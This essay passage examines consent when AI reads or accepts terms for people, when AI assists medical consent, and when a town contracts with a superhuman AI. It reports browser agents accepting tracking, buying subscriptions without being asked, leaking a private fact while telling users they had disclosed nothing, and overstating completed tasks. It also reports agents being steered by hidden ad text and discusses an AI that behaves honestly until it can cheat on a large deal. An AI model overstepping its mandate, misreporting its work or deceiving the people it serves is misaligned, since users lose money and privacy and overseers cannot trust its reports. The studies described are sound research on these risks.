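Models also leave things out when they summarise other legal texts. *Gavel* (2026) scored 12 models' summaries of long court cases against checklists of facts, using precision (how much of what a summary contains is right) and recall (how much of what it should contain is there). Precision was at least ten points higher than recall for ten of the 12, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 66.6 for precision and 55.3 for recall. Three models that accept very long texts also did worse on longer cases. Length should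 matter less for a privacy policy of 3,000 words, and newer models may leave out less. But in 2025 Shuang Liu and colleagues found a similar fault in 19 models asked to find risky clauses in commercial contracts. The open-source models in particular often answered that a contract had no relevant clause when it did.

Omissions are worse than fabrications for someone who relies on a summary, because she can check a clause the summary mentions but won't know to look for one it leaves out. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 policies contain a term she would refuse, and her software finds half of them and never raises a false alarm. It flags 50 policies and passes the other 950, 50 of which contain such a term. A clean report therefore only lowers her risk from 10% to about 5%.

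She can do better by asking a narrow question, such as whether the company trains AI on customers' pictures, and telling the software to quote the sentence that answers it. If the policy doesn't answer the question, she is then more likely to find that out. But she has to know what to ask, and Turow and colleagues' survey suggests that many people don't. And where a policy is vague, such as when it says that the company "may share data with partners", a faithful summary will be just as vague.

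### Consent forms and patients' questions

Hospital consent forms can also be hard to understand, and several groups have tested whether language models can help. In 2024, Rohaid Ali and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had rewritten surgical consent forms from 15 American academic medical centres, lowering their reading level from first-year college to eighth grade. Doctors and a malpractice defence lawyer judged the new forms medically and legally adequate. In 2023, Hannah Decker and colleagues compared ChatGPT's explanations of six common operations with surgeons' explanations. ChatGPT's were easier to read and scored higher overall, largely because the surgeons' often covered benefits and alternatives poorly. Both studies assessed documents and did not measure how well patients understood them. However, Emanuel and colleagues found that plainer forms written by people improved understanding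 a good deal.

Letting people ask questions may help too. Ziang Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that participants in an online study read a consent form better, and felt more in control, when a chatbot took them through it. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen and colleagues, 2025) mentions another trial in which patients completed the consent process 11 days sooner with a model's help, and notes that most such trials have measured feasibility and user experience.

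Allen and colleagues studied what the public thinks of the idea. They showed 376 people in the UK the same transcript, in which a patient called Robin learns about gallbladder surgery and then agrees to it. Some believed that Robin was talking to the surgeon, some to a junior doctor and some to an app called Consent-GPT. In every version, the surgeon checked the consent documents before operating.

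| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 97.6% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |

Most people thus thought the app could help to obtain valid consent, but far fewer liked the idea. The quality of the explanation can't have been the reason, because GPT-4 had written the surgeon's explanation too. Robin could also use the app at any time for two weeks, while the doctors gave him ten minutes on the morning of the operation. When Allen and colleagues asked whether Robin could justifiably sue over a complication, the answers depended far more on whether anyone had warned him than on who did.

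One participant thought a doctor in the room might have read Robin's body language and prompted more questions. The best objection to automated consent in medicine is that a doctor can notice that a patient is frightened and can be held responsible for what she tells him. Allen and colleagues accept much of this. They assume that software cannot take consent, since on many accounts it cannot bear moral responsibility, and that a clinician must still judge whether the patient is competent and choosing freely.

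But patients don't always get that kind of relationship now. In a survey of 550 British surgeons that Allen and colleagues cite, nearly half finished consent discussions in ten minutes or less, and the junior doctors who often take over may know little about the operation. It seems sensible to let software explain the routine facts beforehand, so that a doctor can spend the ten minutes finding out what the patient understood. The doctor would have to avoid treating the transcript as proof of understanding. Appelbaum's interviewee could define "random" but still didn't believe that chance would choose her treatment, and this emerged only when a person asked about her own case.

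None of this counts against using software to read the photo company's terms, because the woman has no relationship with anyone there to lose.

### Agents that click for people

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a table at the best sushi restaurant. The agent has to check her location and calendar and visit many websites that she never named. Any of those sites may show a consent banner, which the agent has to handle.

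Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, sent one agent to popular websites with instructions to visit ten pages on each and dismiss anything that got in the way. On the 445 sites with usable records, it clicked on consent prompts 273 times. It accepted outright 201 times, pressed something like "OK" 47 times, opened the settings 23 times and refused once. In the ten seconds after a consent click that the site registered, scripts loaded from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page.

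The agent ran on a small open model, and Sakib and colleagues caution that others may behave differently. They did not record what their human participants clicked. As a rough comparison, Farronato and colleagues' participants refused on 14% of neutral banners in ordinary browsing. The agent's instructions did not mention privacy, so it had no reason to look for a way to refuse. Sakib and colleagues want the makers of such agents to let users choose explicitly how the agent handles consent.

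In an earlier experiment, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, asked agents to summarise the main article on a copy of an Austrian news site. They tried three cookie banners, each with the option to refuse on a second screen, and counted how often each model accepted in ten runs:

| Banner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer that the agent could ignore | 0 | 10 | 10 |
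| Box that blocked the page | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Box with crude pressure and contradictory claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models identified a banner reading "ATTENTION: This offer expires automatically!" as a trick, but an ordinary banner that hid the option to refuse worked on them as it does on people. None of the models opened the settings.

Telling an agent to refuse tracking helps, but doesn't always stop it from accepting. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues found in *Invisible Consent* (2026) that some agents accepted tracking even when told to deny everything, especially on manipulative designs. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* reports that four of eight agents chose "accept all" at least once, although "deny all" was just as easy to reach.

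Agents can also commit people to payments. Nitu and colleagues gave their agents made-up card details and told them to enter any sweepstake on the site. The only sweepstake required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude each bought the subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini did so in seven. The agents treated the purchase as part of the request to enter. OpenAI's Operator, which pauses for confirmation before sensitive steps, declined such tasks.

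Users may not catch these mistakes by asking the agent what it did, because its account can be wrong. In *BrowserArena* (2025), agents worked on 80 tasks involving the BBC's website, which showed a privacy banner. Some agents reported finishing more often than they had actually closed the banner. *AgentTell* (2026) tested a more serious case, in which agents learned a private fact on one site, such as the user's trade union membership, and then had to register the user for an event on another. The user had asked them to keep the fact private, and the form offered a way to register without naming an organisation. Agents that had read the affiliation registered through the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions that leaked information, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

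### Whether the agent's click binds the user

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody saw the terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's shopping agents can probably bind the people who use them.

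When a software agent signs a person up for a service, it is harder to say which terms she has accepted. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks whether the user accepts when she sets up the agent or when it later clicks, and whether an arbitration clause becomes part of the contract. American courts usually look for notice on the screen, but a woman who tells an agent on Monday to find her cheap photo storage sees no screen when it opens an account on Friday. The law generally treats a person as knowing what her human agent knew, and if courts did the same for software, she would be treated as knowing the terms the program had read. *Artificial acceptance*, from the law firm Cripps, explains that under British law unread terms bind a customer if the seller gave her a fair chance to see them, and asks what happens if only an AI system saw them.

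A software agent that exceeds its instructions may still bind the person using it. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of conference slides, explains that a merchant may reasonably believe an agent has authority because it came through the user's own account. The 1999 act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with the other side's program, such as ordering 11 items instead of one, but it does not clearly cover mistakes made by their own program.

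European law gives software no legal personality, so Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says "I Agree," Who's Consenting?* treats an AI agent's click as an act on the user's behalf under the law of agency. It recommends setting budgets for agents, listing the sites they may use and giving users a way to stop them. Permission to use personal data is a separate matter, and an agent's click on a consent banner the user never heard about hardly seems to be informed consent under the GDPR, though the website receives only a click.

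A website's owner may also object to the agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser whose agent shops in customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports a provisional finding that an agent's unauthorised access to password-protected Amazon accounts may break federal and Californian computer-access law. The law firm thinks that breaking a website's terms may give rise to such claims, and that the user's consent may not be enough to prevent them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues instead that an agent is a tool like a browser, so someone entitled to use a site should be able to send an agent there, within limits she has authorised.

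*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that would let a website check that a person had authorised an agent. These would settle many disputes about authority, but they would not show what the person understood when authorising the agent. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, holds that consent is valid only if the person pays adequate attention, intends to consent and has true beliefs about the other party, and that an agent consenting for its user has to meet such standards.

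When a user tells software to find cheap storage, that instruction can count as her agreement to open an account at a low price. For the other terms, the instruction resembles Llewellyn's blanket assent, and it would be a stretch to say that she agreed to let the company scan her sister's face.

### Judging the adviser

Someone who lets software read or accept terms for her no longer needs to understand them, but she has to judge whether the software is accurate and whose interests it serves. This can be much easier. Reading every policy would take her hundreds of hours a year, but one assistant could handle them all, and a consumer organisation could test it on a few hundred contracts and publish the results. She can also test it herself by having it quote the clause behind each answer. If she only wants an agent to refuse optional cookies, she can check it on a handful of sites, and a mistake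 will rarely do her much harm.

The software's advice is harder to judge when its maker has a stake in the answer. Google's chatbot might describe Google's terms fairly, but a customer could not tell from the answer alone. The software also collects data. According to Help Net Security, four of the eight browser agents saved profile data by default, and one of these did so without telling users or letting them delete the data. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) points out that an agent needs to know a great deal about a person to predict which requests she would accept. She must also accept the software's own terms, which she probably won't read.

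The photo company can also try to influence the adviser. When Nitu and colleagues added hidden text to advertisements, readable by software but invisible to visitors, the three models clicked the advertisements in 29 of 30 runs. A company could use hidden text to influence a smart reader in the same way.

There may also be no one legally responsible for the chatbot's advice, whereas a doctor who fails to mention a serious risk can be sued. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable when its chatbot misdescribed the airline's refund rules, because a company is responsible for the information on its own website. But the photo company made no promise about what someone else's chatbot would say. If that chatbot overlooks a clause, she is probably still bound by it, and the chatbot's own terms usually warn her not to rely on its answers.

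Even with a perfect summary of the terms, a person can still only accept or refuse them. *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent*, an article that the IEEE Computer Society summarises, accepts that automation may improve such take-it-or-leave-it offers but argues that people and AI systems should aim for a partnership in which consent is ongoing.

Advice is most likely to mislead when nobody can look up the right answer. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, worries about decisions that are hard to reverse and may change what a person values, such as choosing a career. A score or a confident recommendation can make such a choice look settled when nobody can know what the outcome will be worth to the person choosing. A patient considering psychedelic therapy could check a chatbot's figure for how many others improved, but she has no comparable way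 to check its claim that the therapy is right for her.

Ji thinks this does the most harm to people with few other advisers, because they rely mainly on the software's recommendation, while others would compare it with a friend's or a doctor's opinion. People with few advisers also stand to gain the most from a free explanation of a lease or a consent form, so keeping such software from them would be a poor remedy. Ji argues philosophically and does not estimate how often people are misled. Ji wants the software to state what it cannot know and which values its recommendation assumes. These statements would be easy to add, though a company that sells advice has some reason to sound sure.

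## Agreeing to a deal with an AI that no human can understand

A chatbot can help the woman with the photo account because a patient lawyer could, in principle, explain her terms. In an incomprehensible deal, nobody could explain the terms, even with unlimited time, because the important consequences are beyond what people can understand. This differs from radical ignorance, in which someone agrees before anyone can know the outcome, because here the AI may know quite well what it will do.

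Imagine a town of 20,000 people with $100 million in savings, an old water system and pensions to pay. An AI far more capable than any human adviser offers to run the town's finances for 30 years. It would invest the savings, negotiate the debts and decide when to replace the pipes, and it forecasts lower taxes. The contract is public, and the councillors can ask whatever they like. They vote to accept the offer, although neither they nor the accountants they hire can follow the reasoning behind the AI's plan.

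Governments already sign things that most of their members don't understand. In the early 1990s Robert Citron, the treasurer of Orange County in California, borrowed heavily to bet that interest rates would stay low. An accountant named John Moorlach saw the danger and ran against him in 1994, but the voters re-elected Citron. By December the county's investment fund had lost more than $1.5 billion and the county was bankrupt. Citron's investments were complicated, but Moorlach understood them well enough to warn everyone else. Nobody in the town understands the deal with the AI well enough to do that.

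### What the council's vote permits

The case against treating the council's vote as consent has four steps:

1. Consent permits an act only under some description that the person consenting grasps.
2. A much more capable AI may do things whose important features fit no description that people could grasp.
3. The council's vote therefore permits what the AI does only in rough outline, as "managing the town's money".
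4. Permission in outline does not extend to important features that the outline leaves out.

The claim about descriptions comes from ordinary cases. In Millum and Bromwich's biopsy example, whether Vincent consented to the gun needle depends on what he and his doctor meant by "needle". Dougherty's example seems to count against the claim, because Cameron permits Taylor to carry out a surprise that Cameron couldn't have described. Perhaps the council has likewise agreed to be surprised. But Cameron's permission doesn't cover a punch, and Taylor knows that without being told because they have roughly the same idea of a harmless surprise. For the council's agreement to work the same way, the AI would need an equally good idea of what a town would never accept.

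It is harder to show that acts beyond human description exist, because anyone who could give an example would have described it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, Conitzer gets around this with an analogy in which ants have somehow made humans serve them. In one scenario, the humans are rewarded with deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ant colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before anyone kills it. The ants would never have agreed to this, but they could not have forbidden it in advance, because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

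A defender of the deal might argue that the council would have agreed if it had understood. Doctors reason this way when they treat an unconscious patient as she would have wished, based on views she held before her accident. This may not work for the council, which has never had views about options it can't conceive of. Another of Conitzer's scenarios illustrates the problem. A human committee tries to work out whether ants would want to travel on spaceships close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The committee can't ask the ants, and its members disagree about how to interpret what ants do. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, since ants that could understand the offer would no longer be much like ants.

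Conitzer is writing about how people could instruct a superintelligent AI, and he assumes that such an AI is possible. He also considers reasons why the gap between people and AI might be smaller. AI might end up only somewhat smarter than people, or people might be able to learn anything that matters, given enough time and help. He finds the second idea more plausible but sees no grounds for confidence in it, and he points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But physicists can predict the behavior of quantum systems extremely well, and engineers use the theory to build computer chips, so people can sometimes manage safely with things they do not intuitively understand.

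An AI might also surpass people only in speed and scale. If it made a million ordinary trades a day, no councillor could read them all, but auditors could check a sample. The argument applies fully only to an AI whose individual decisions auditors could not understand.

The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy goes further, arguing in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some decisions of superintelligent systems can never be explained, even in principle. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) offers a short proof that people cannot predict those decisions either. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. If informed consent requires someone to be able to explain or predict what will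 happen, nobody could give informed consent to such a system's decisions.

The proof shows less than it seems to. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's every move, but she can predict some of them and be almost certain that she will lose. Similarly, the council needs to predict only whether the pensions will get paid, not every decision the AI will make. *On Controllability of AI* itself acknowledges that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible.

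### Consenting to surgery in outline

Hardly any patient could explain how a surgeon removes a gallbladder, yet people routinely consent to the operation. They know that they will be asleep while the surgeon takes out the organ and closes the wound. If knowing that much is enough for consent, it may seem odd to demand that the council understand more.

The patient's outline, however, includes most of what she cares about, such as the pain, the scar and the small chance of dying. It leaves out details she would hardly ever want to know, such as which clamp the surgeon uses. The surgeon can also tell her how often the operation goes wrong, because thousands of people have had it. Other surgeons understand the details and could testify if hers had been careless. The council's outline may leave out something that would have made the council refuse, and nobody can tell its members what is missing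 or how likely the deal is to go wrong.

Philosophical accounts of valid consent differ on this case. Millum and Bromwich require only that people have a correct rough description of what they are agreeing to and that whoever asks for their consent is honest, so on their view the council's consent could be valid as long as the AI really is managing money. Dougherty requires people to understand the major risks, including roughly how likely they are. The councillors might understand that the town could lose everything without knowing even roughly how likely that is. The right not to know doesn't help, because the councillors haven't turned down any information they could have used.

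### Limits that anyone can check

A more promising reply is that the council can set limits on results. It could write into the contract that the town must never lose more than a tenth of its savings. Anyone can compare a bank balance with that limit, so the council wouldn't need to understand how the AI invests.

This works well for losses that build up slowly. It works badly for a strategy that nearly always makes a little money and occasionally loses a fortune, as selling insurance against rare disasters does. Suppose a strategy earns the town $4 million in a normal year but has a 1 in 20 chance each year of losing $90 million. Its average yearly result, in millions of dollars, is

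0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 90 = −0.7

So the town loses money on average, but it has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of ten good years in a row. During those years the balance never falls, so the council has good reason to think the deal is working. When a bad year comes, the town loses nine times the limit, and the limit does not recover the money.

The AI could also stay within the limit by damaging something the limit doesn't measure. It could keep the balance high by putting off repairs to the water pipes or by guaranteeing another company's debts for a fee. A careful lawyer would add rules against both, but nobody can write a rule against an act they have no concept of, just as the ants couldn't write one against the farms.

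A stricter limit would allow only actions that people recognise. This would make a deal safer, but partly by ruling out what made the AI worth hiring. Conitzer also describes this option. When a fungus strikes the ant colonies, the humans in his example may steer infected ants away from the nest, because ants understand being moved, but they may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

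Even so, this reply works for some deals. If the council gives the AI $10 million but no power to borrow or to sign anything in the town's name, the most the town can lose is about $10 million. The councillors understand that, even if they never learn what the AI did with the money. They have consented to a gamble with a known maximum loss, as people do when they buy a lottery ticket. The 30-year contract for all of the town's finances has no such maximum.

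### Asking the AI to explain

The council could also ask the AI to explain its plan in words that councillors understand. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a useful explanation must be simpler than the full system and still keep everything relevant to the decision. A bank's software can often give such an explanation when it refuses someone a mortgage because her income is too low. If a plan has thousands of interacting reasons, any explanation short enough to follow may omit the reason that matters.

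The councillors might also find a bad explanation convincing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's minds more than championship debaters did, and that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Most of the effect had faded at a follow-up five to ten months later, but a council could have signed the deal by then.

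Explanations do help when someone can check them. If the AI says that refinancing a $40 million water bond at 3% instead of 4% would save $400,000 a year in interest, any accountant can confirm it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A mathematician, for example, can verify a proof that she would never have discovered. The council should be glad to accept proposals it can check, even if the AI's reasoning is strange. But the only way to check a claim that the whole plan will leave the town better off in 30 years is to wait 30 years. A second AI could review the plan, but then the council would have to decide whether to trust it.

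### How sure the town would have to be

If the councillors can't judge the plan itself, they can still ask how confident they would need to be that it is benign. The calculation below is only an illustration and uses invented figures.

Suppose that each resident gains B dollars if the deal is benign and loses L dollars if it isn't. If p is the chance that it is benign, signing is worth more than refusing when

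p × B > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B)

If a benign deal would gain each resident $100 and a bad one would cost each only $10, the town should sign when the chance that the deal is benign is above 9%. If a bad deal would cost each resident $100,000, because they lose their pensions and can't sell their houses, that chance has to be above 99.9%.

Reading the contract can't give the council that much confidence. Even software that reads ordinary terms, which people can understand, leaves things out. Confidence would have to come from a track record. Suppose each deal of a certain kind has the same chance q of going bad. The chance that n deals in a row all go well is then (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives roughly

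q ≈ 3 / n

After n deals without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the council would need to see about 3,000 comparable deals without a failure.

| Loss per resident if the deal is bad | Chance that it is benign must exceed | Deals without a failure needed |
|---|---|---|
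| $10 | 9% | 2 |
| $1,000 | 91% | 32 |
| $100,000 | 99.9% | about 3,000 |

Someone could reasonably accept fewer clean deals. If she starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely, then after n clean deals she would put the chance that the next one fails at 1 in n + 2. She would need only about 1,000 clean deals. But the formula treats a dollar lost as no worse than a dollar not gained. Most people would give up considerably more than that to avoid ruin, which raises the number of clean deals they would need.

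The bar also depends on what happens if the town refuses. Suppose it is already heading for bankruptcy, and that refusing will cost each resident D dollars. The condition becomes

p > (L − D) / (L + B)

If D is $50,000 and the worst case is still $100,000, the required chance falls from 99.9% to about 50%. A desperate town can therefore sensibly accept an offer that a prosperous one should reject, just as Miguel, who had nearly run out of treatments, could sensibly try an unproven vaccine. But desperation also makes the town easier to exploit.

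### Why a clean record may not be enough

A track record is hardest to get for long deals like the town's. If 3,000 towns signed 30-year contracts tomorrow, nobody would have the full results for 30 years, and by then it would be too late for those towns to decide differently. Results from one-year contracts would arrive sooner but wouldn't show what happens in the twentieth year. Orange County's fund, for example, had done well for years before interest rates rose.

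The rule of three also assumes that deals fail independently of one another. If one AI ran the finances of all 3,000 towns, a single flaw could ruin them all in the same week. Until the flaw showed, the AI's record would look like 3,000 successes, but it would be closer to a single unfinished trial.

Most importantly, the rule assumes that failures happen by chance, but a dishonest AI may behave perfectly until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. Suppose that before looking at any records, the council thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the AI is a patient cheat of this kind. An honest AI and a patient cheat would both complete 3,000 small deals without a failure, so that record gives the council no reason to change its estimate. The chance that the AI is honest is still 99%, well short of the 99.9% that the high-stakes deal requires.

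A clean record rules out many careless or impatient systems, which may be most of the bad ones. It is also good evidence about the next small deal, because even a system waiting to cheat on a large deal will behave well in a small one. The record is least informative about a deal much larger than any before it.

### The case for small, repeated deals

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that highly capable AIs should be able to make enforceable contracts with people, own property and sue people who harm them. At present an AI is its owner's property. It can't make enforceable contracts, and the owner may switch it off or take whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein worry that a capable AI whose goals differ from its owner's would therefore have little to lose by fighting.

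They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. In their model, humans and AIs each get 3,000 points if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore attacks. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it.

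Ordinary trade is one way around this problem. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power that it can use as it likes. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce, and in the model each side earns 3 points per trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have got by attacking, so both do better by continuing to trade.

Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out an important possibility, that trading will stop for other reasons. If there is some chance after each trade that the relationship will end, the expected total from trading is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06% per trade. Salib and Goldstein note that allowing for impatience would make cooperation take longer to pay off. They also accept that an AI would have no reason to keep trading if it could win easily and had nothing to gain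 from human work, but they think it would have to be extremely powerful before that happened. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might hire them, much as a busy surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist.

Salib and Goldstein's argument supports the vaccine deal much better than the town's contract. Doctors can test a vaccine in a trial, and anyone can measure how much computing power changes hands, so both sides know whether they have gained. Salib and Goldstein assume this knowledge when they give each side 3 points in their model. In an incomprehensible deal, the human side can't tell whether it has gained 3 points or lost 300. The town's contract is also neither small nor repeated. If the councillors followed Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, they would probably offer the AI one task for one year, with a result they could measure.

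Contract law already protects people who are likely to misjudge a bargain. Salib and Goldstein observe that courts in most US states won't enforce children's contracts, except for necessities such as food, because children would agree to foolish bargains. They mention this as a reason to delay giving contract rights to AIs, since today's systems also make foolish bargains. But if an AI ever becomes as far ahead of the councillors as they are of a six-year-old, the same reasoning would protect the councillors.

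The AI must also care about what the contract offers, or the threat of losing it won't keep the AI honest. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, sometimes with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered a deal, Claude took it more than 75% of the time. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models at Anthropic. One experiment on an older model can't show what future systems will want, but it suggests that payment may not work on an AI as it does on a contractor.

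Transformer also raises the question of whom a deal would bind. Many copies of a model can run at once, and a promise from one may not commit the rest. If the town contracts with a company that supplies the AI, the company is bound and the town can sue it. That is a good reason to insist on a human or corporate signatory, although a company may not be able to pay for the ruin of a town.

### Whether an AI would keep promises as people do

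The legal scholar John Linarelli doubts that incentives are enough. According to Nancy Kim's 2021 review in the online law journal Jotwell, his article *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* (2019) would let AIs make their own contracts only once they had minds that worked like human ones. He argues that contract law exists to help people cooperate, and that people interpret one another's promises through shared norms. An AI with different values and abilities might follow norms that people couldn't understand or reasonably accept, and cooperation would then fail.

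Shared norms matter because no contract spells out everything. A builder who promises to repair a roof by Friday knows he may not do it by removing the top floor, even if the contract doesn't say so. Longer and vaguer contracts rely more on shared norms, and a 30-year promise to manage a town's finances relies on them for nearly everything. An AI could know human norms very well from reading about them and still not feel bound by them.

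Linarelli recognises that under existing contract law, an AI that produced the right words at the right time could pass as a contracting party even if it did not understand what a promise was. Courts judge whether someone intended to make a contract by what that person said and did, not by what was in their mind. He compares this to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's. The courts' rule also applies to the town, whose vote counts as agreement whether or not anyone understood the plan.

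Kim remarks that one could say the law has already admitted parties without human qualities, since it lets corporations make contracts. Salib and Goldstein rely on the same comparison and argue that an AI need not be conscious or share human values, as long as it responds to incentives. Corporations are a helpful precedent, but as Linarelli notes, they still have to act through people. Those people had much the same schooling as everyone else, can go to prison, and sometimes refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

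Incentives also depend on someone noticing a breach. A judge decides whether a party has broken a contract by comparing what happened with what the party promised. She can do this if the AI promised a vaccine. If it promised to "act in the town's long-term interest" by means nobody can follow, she can't tell whether it is doing a superb job or robbing the town. People who worry about shared norms and people who trust incentives should therefore both be reluctant to sign such a contract.

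### People who never signed

Only the councillors voted for the contract, but the town's other residents will live with it for 30 years, including those who opposed it, those who move there later and those not yet born.

Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, illustrates this problem with self-driving cars. The buyer signs forms that protect the manufacturer, but nobody asks the pedestrian the car may hit. Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, uses "societal informed consent" to mean that a society should agree to a risky technology before its members have to live with it. He admits that sending everyone a detailed consent form would be wildly impractical, so he looks instead to elected representatives and a public debate about which uses of AI people want.

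A vote gives the council authority, but not the consent of every resident. A resident who voted against the councillors hasn't given up any claim of her own, and the other residents can't give it up for her. Democracies ask people to accept decisions they opposed partly because they can vote for someone else next time. A 30-year contract weakens that justification, because in a town that holds elections every four years, the next seven councils will inherit a contract they didn't make. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to let one council bind later ones in matters of government, though they have been more lenient about business contracts.

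Voters also need some idea of how well their representatives are doing. After ten good years, voters couldn't tell whether the AI was managing the money well or following a strategy like the one that earns $4 million in most years and then loses $90 million. They could re-elect the councillors or vote them out, but they would be judging them on something that neither the voters nor the councillors understood.

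A society can still make some meaningful decisions about deals it doesn't understand. Its members can decide that they don't want an AI to run their pensions without knowing how it would do so. Dougherty suggests that refusing takes less understanding than agreeing, which seems right here, because people who refuse keep arrangements they already know. A public debate of the sort Green wants could therefore settle which parts of life to keep out of such contracts, even if it could never settle whether a particular contract was good.

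Refusing protects people only from their own government's deals. If a town refuses and the town upstream signs, the AI upstream may decide how much water to leave in the river. The people downstream would live with a decision they never agreed to and that nobody in either town could explain.

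## Safeguards that could stand in for understanding

The town's councillors can't understand the AI's plan, and the woman with the photo account will probably never read her terms. Both might still be reasonably safe if something else gave them the protection that understanding is supposed to give. Ethics review and stopping rules provide some of that protection for people in drug trials, and Steinberg thinks institutions like these can make ignorant consent valid. Lawyers and researchers have proposed other safeguards for online terms and for agreements about a world that AI has transformed. To protect the town, a safeguard would have to work against a party far more capable than the people relying on it.

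### Murky consent

Solove writes on the Privacy + Security Blog that after 25 years of studying privacy he still doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices about his own data. To judge one organisation's request properly, he would have to question its privacy officer and engineers and examine its algorithms and the data behind them, then do the same for thousands of others.

He therefore wants the law to admit that most consent to data use is a fiction, and to let it permit less. At present the law tends to treat consent as all or nothing. "Murky consent" would lie in between. A click would give the company a weak, limited licence, which the person could revoke and a regulator or court could declare invalid. In return, the company would take on four duties:

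- It must ask in a way that suits the risk. A posted notice might be enough for something harmless, but a risky use would need a warning and a step that slows people down.
- It may not use the data in ways that people would not reasonably expect.
- It must put the person's interests before its own, which is the fiduciary duty that lawyers and trustees owe their clients.
- It may not create unreasonable risks for the person or for society.

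Under these duties, the photo company could not start training an image generator on the woman's pictures just by adding a sentence to its terms, even if she clicked "I agree" to the new version. Solove would also strike out most clauses that stop customers from suing.

Murky consent protects people who haven't read the terms or have misunderstood them. It also helps when nobody could have foreseen how the data would be used, because the company's duties apply when it uses the data.

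Some privacy laws already include a few of these duties, though Solove complains that regulators often enforce them weakly. He compares his approach with the regulation of medicines, where patients can choose a risky drug, but the FDA first excludes drugs whose benefits don't outweigh their risks. Others still hope to improve consent itself, which Solove considers futile. One of the two main parts of Elvy's *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024), an invited response to Solove, is about making consent more meaningful.

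Companies could seldom be sure that a use of data was lawful, and they would dislike that. Solove wants this uncertainty, and says that using data under murky consent should feel "like walking a minefield". But a large company can pay lawyers to work out what is allowed, while a small one with a harmless idea might give up.

The duties would do little for the town, because no judge could tell whether the AI was putting the town's interests first. An investigator, by contrast, can find out whether the photo company sold someone's pictures.

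### The charge of paternalism

If a court can cancel an adult's agreement because it was bad for her, the court is in a sense choosing for her. Solove takes this worry seriously but replies that the law already limits what people can accept. People can work as firefighters but can't consent to flammable products, and they can buy unhealthy food but not tainted food. He points out that reasonable people buy lottery tickets, and he would invalidate consent only to unreasonable risks.

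This is a good answer for the woman with the photo account. She never decided to let the company scan her sister's face, so a rule against scanning doesn't override any decision she made. It is a weaker answer for a man who understands what a face scan reveals and would sell his for $50 a month. Solove would let a company seek his actual consent but expects that to be "quite difficult", so many companies wouldn't try, and the man couldn't sell his scan to them.

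The charge is weakest where other people bear the consequences. A law that stopped the council from signing a 30-year contract would restrict nine or ten councillors and protect thousands of residents who never voted for it.

### Deals that depend on not knowing

Safeguards usually treat ignorance as a danger, but some deals are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. A homeowner can insure against lightning before it strikes but not afterwards. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies this to a possible "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI advances so fast that it transforms the world within a few years. The paper argues that some good deals will no longer be available if society puts off lasting commitments until it knows more about the outcome, as many people think it should.

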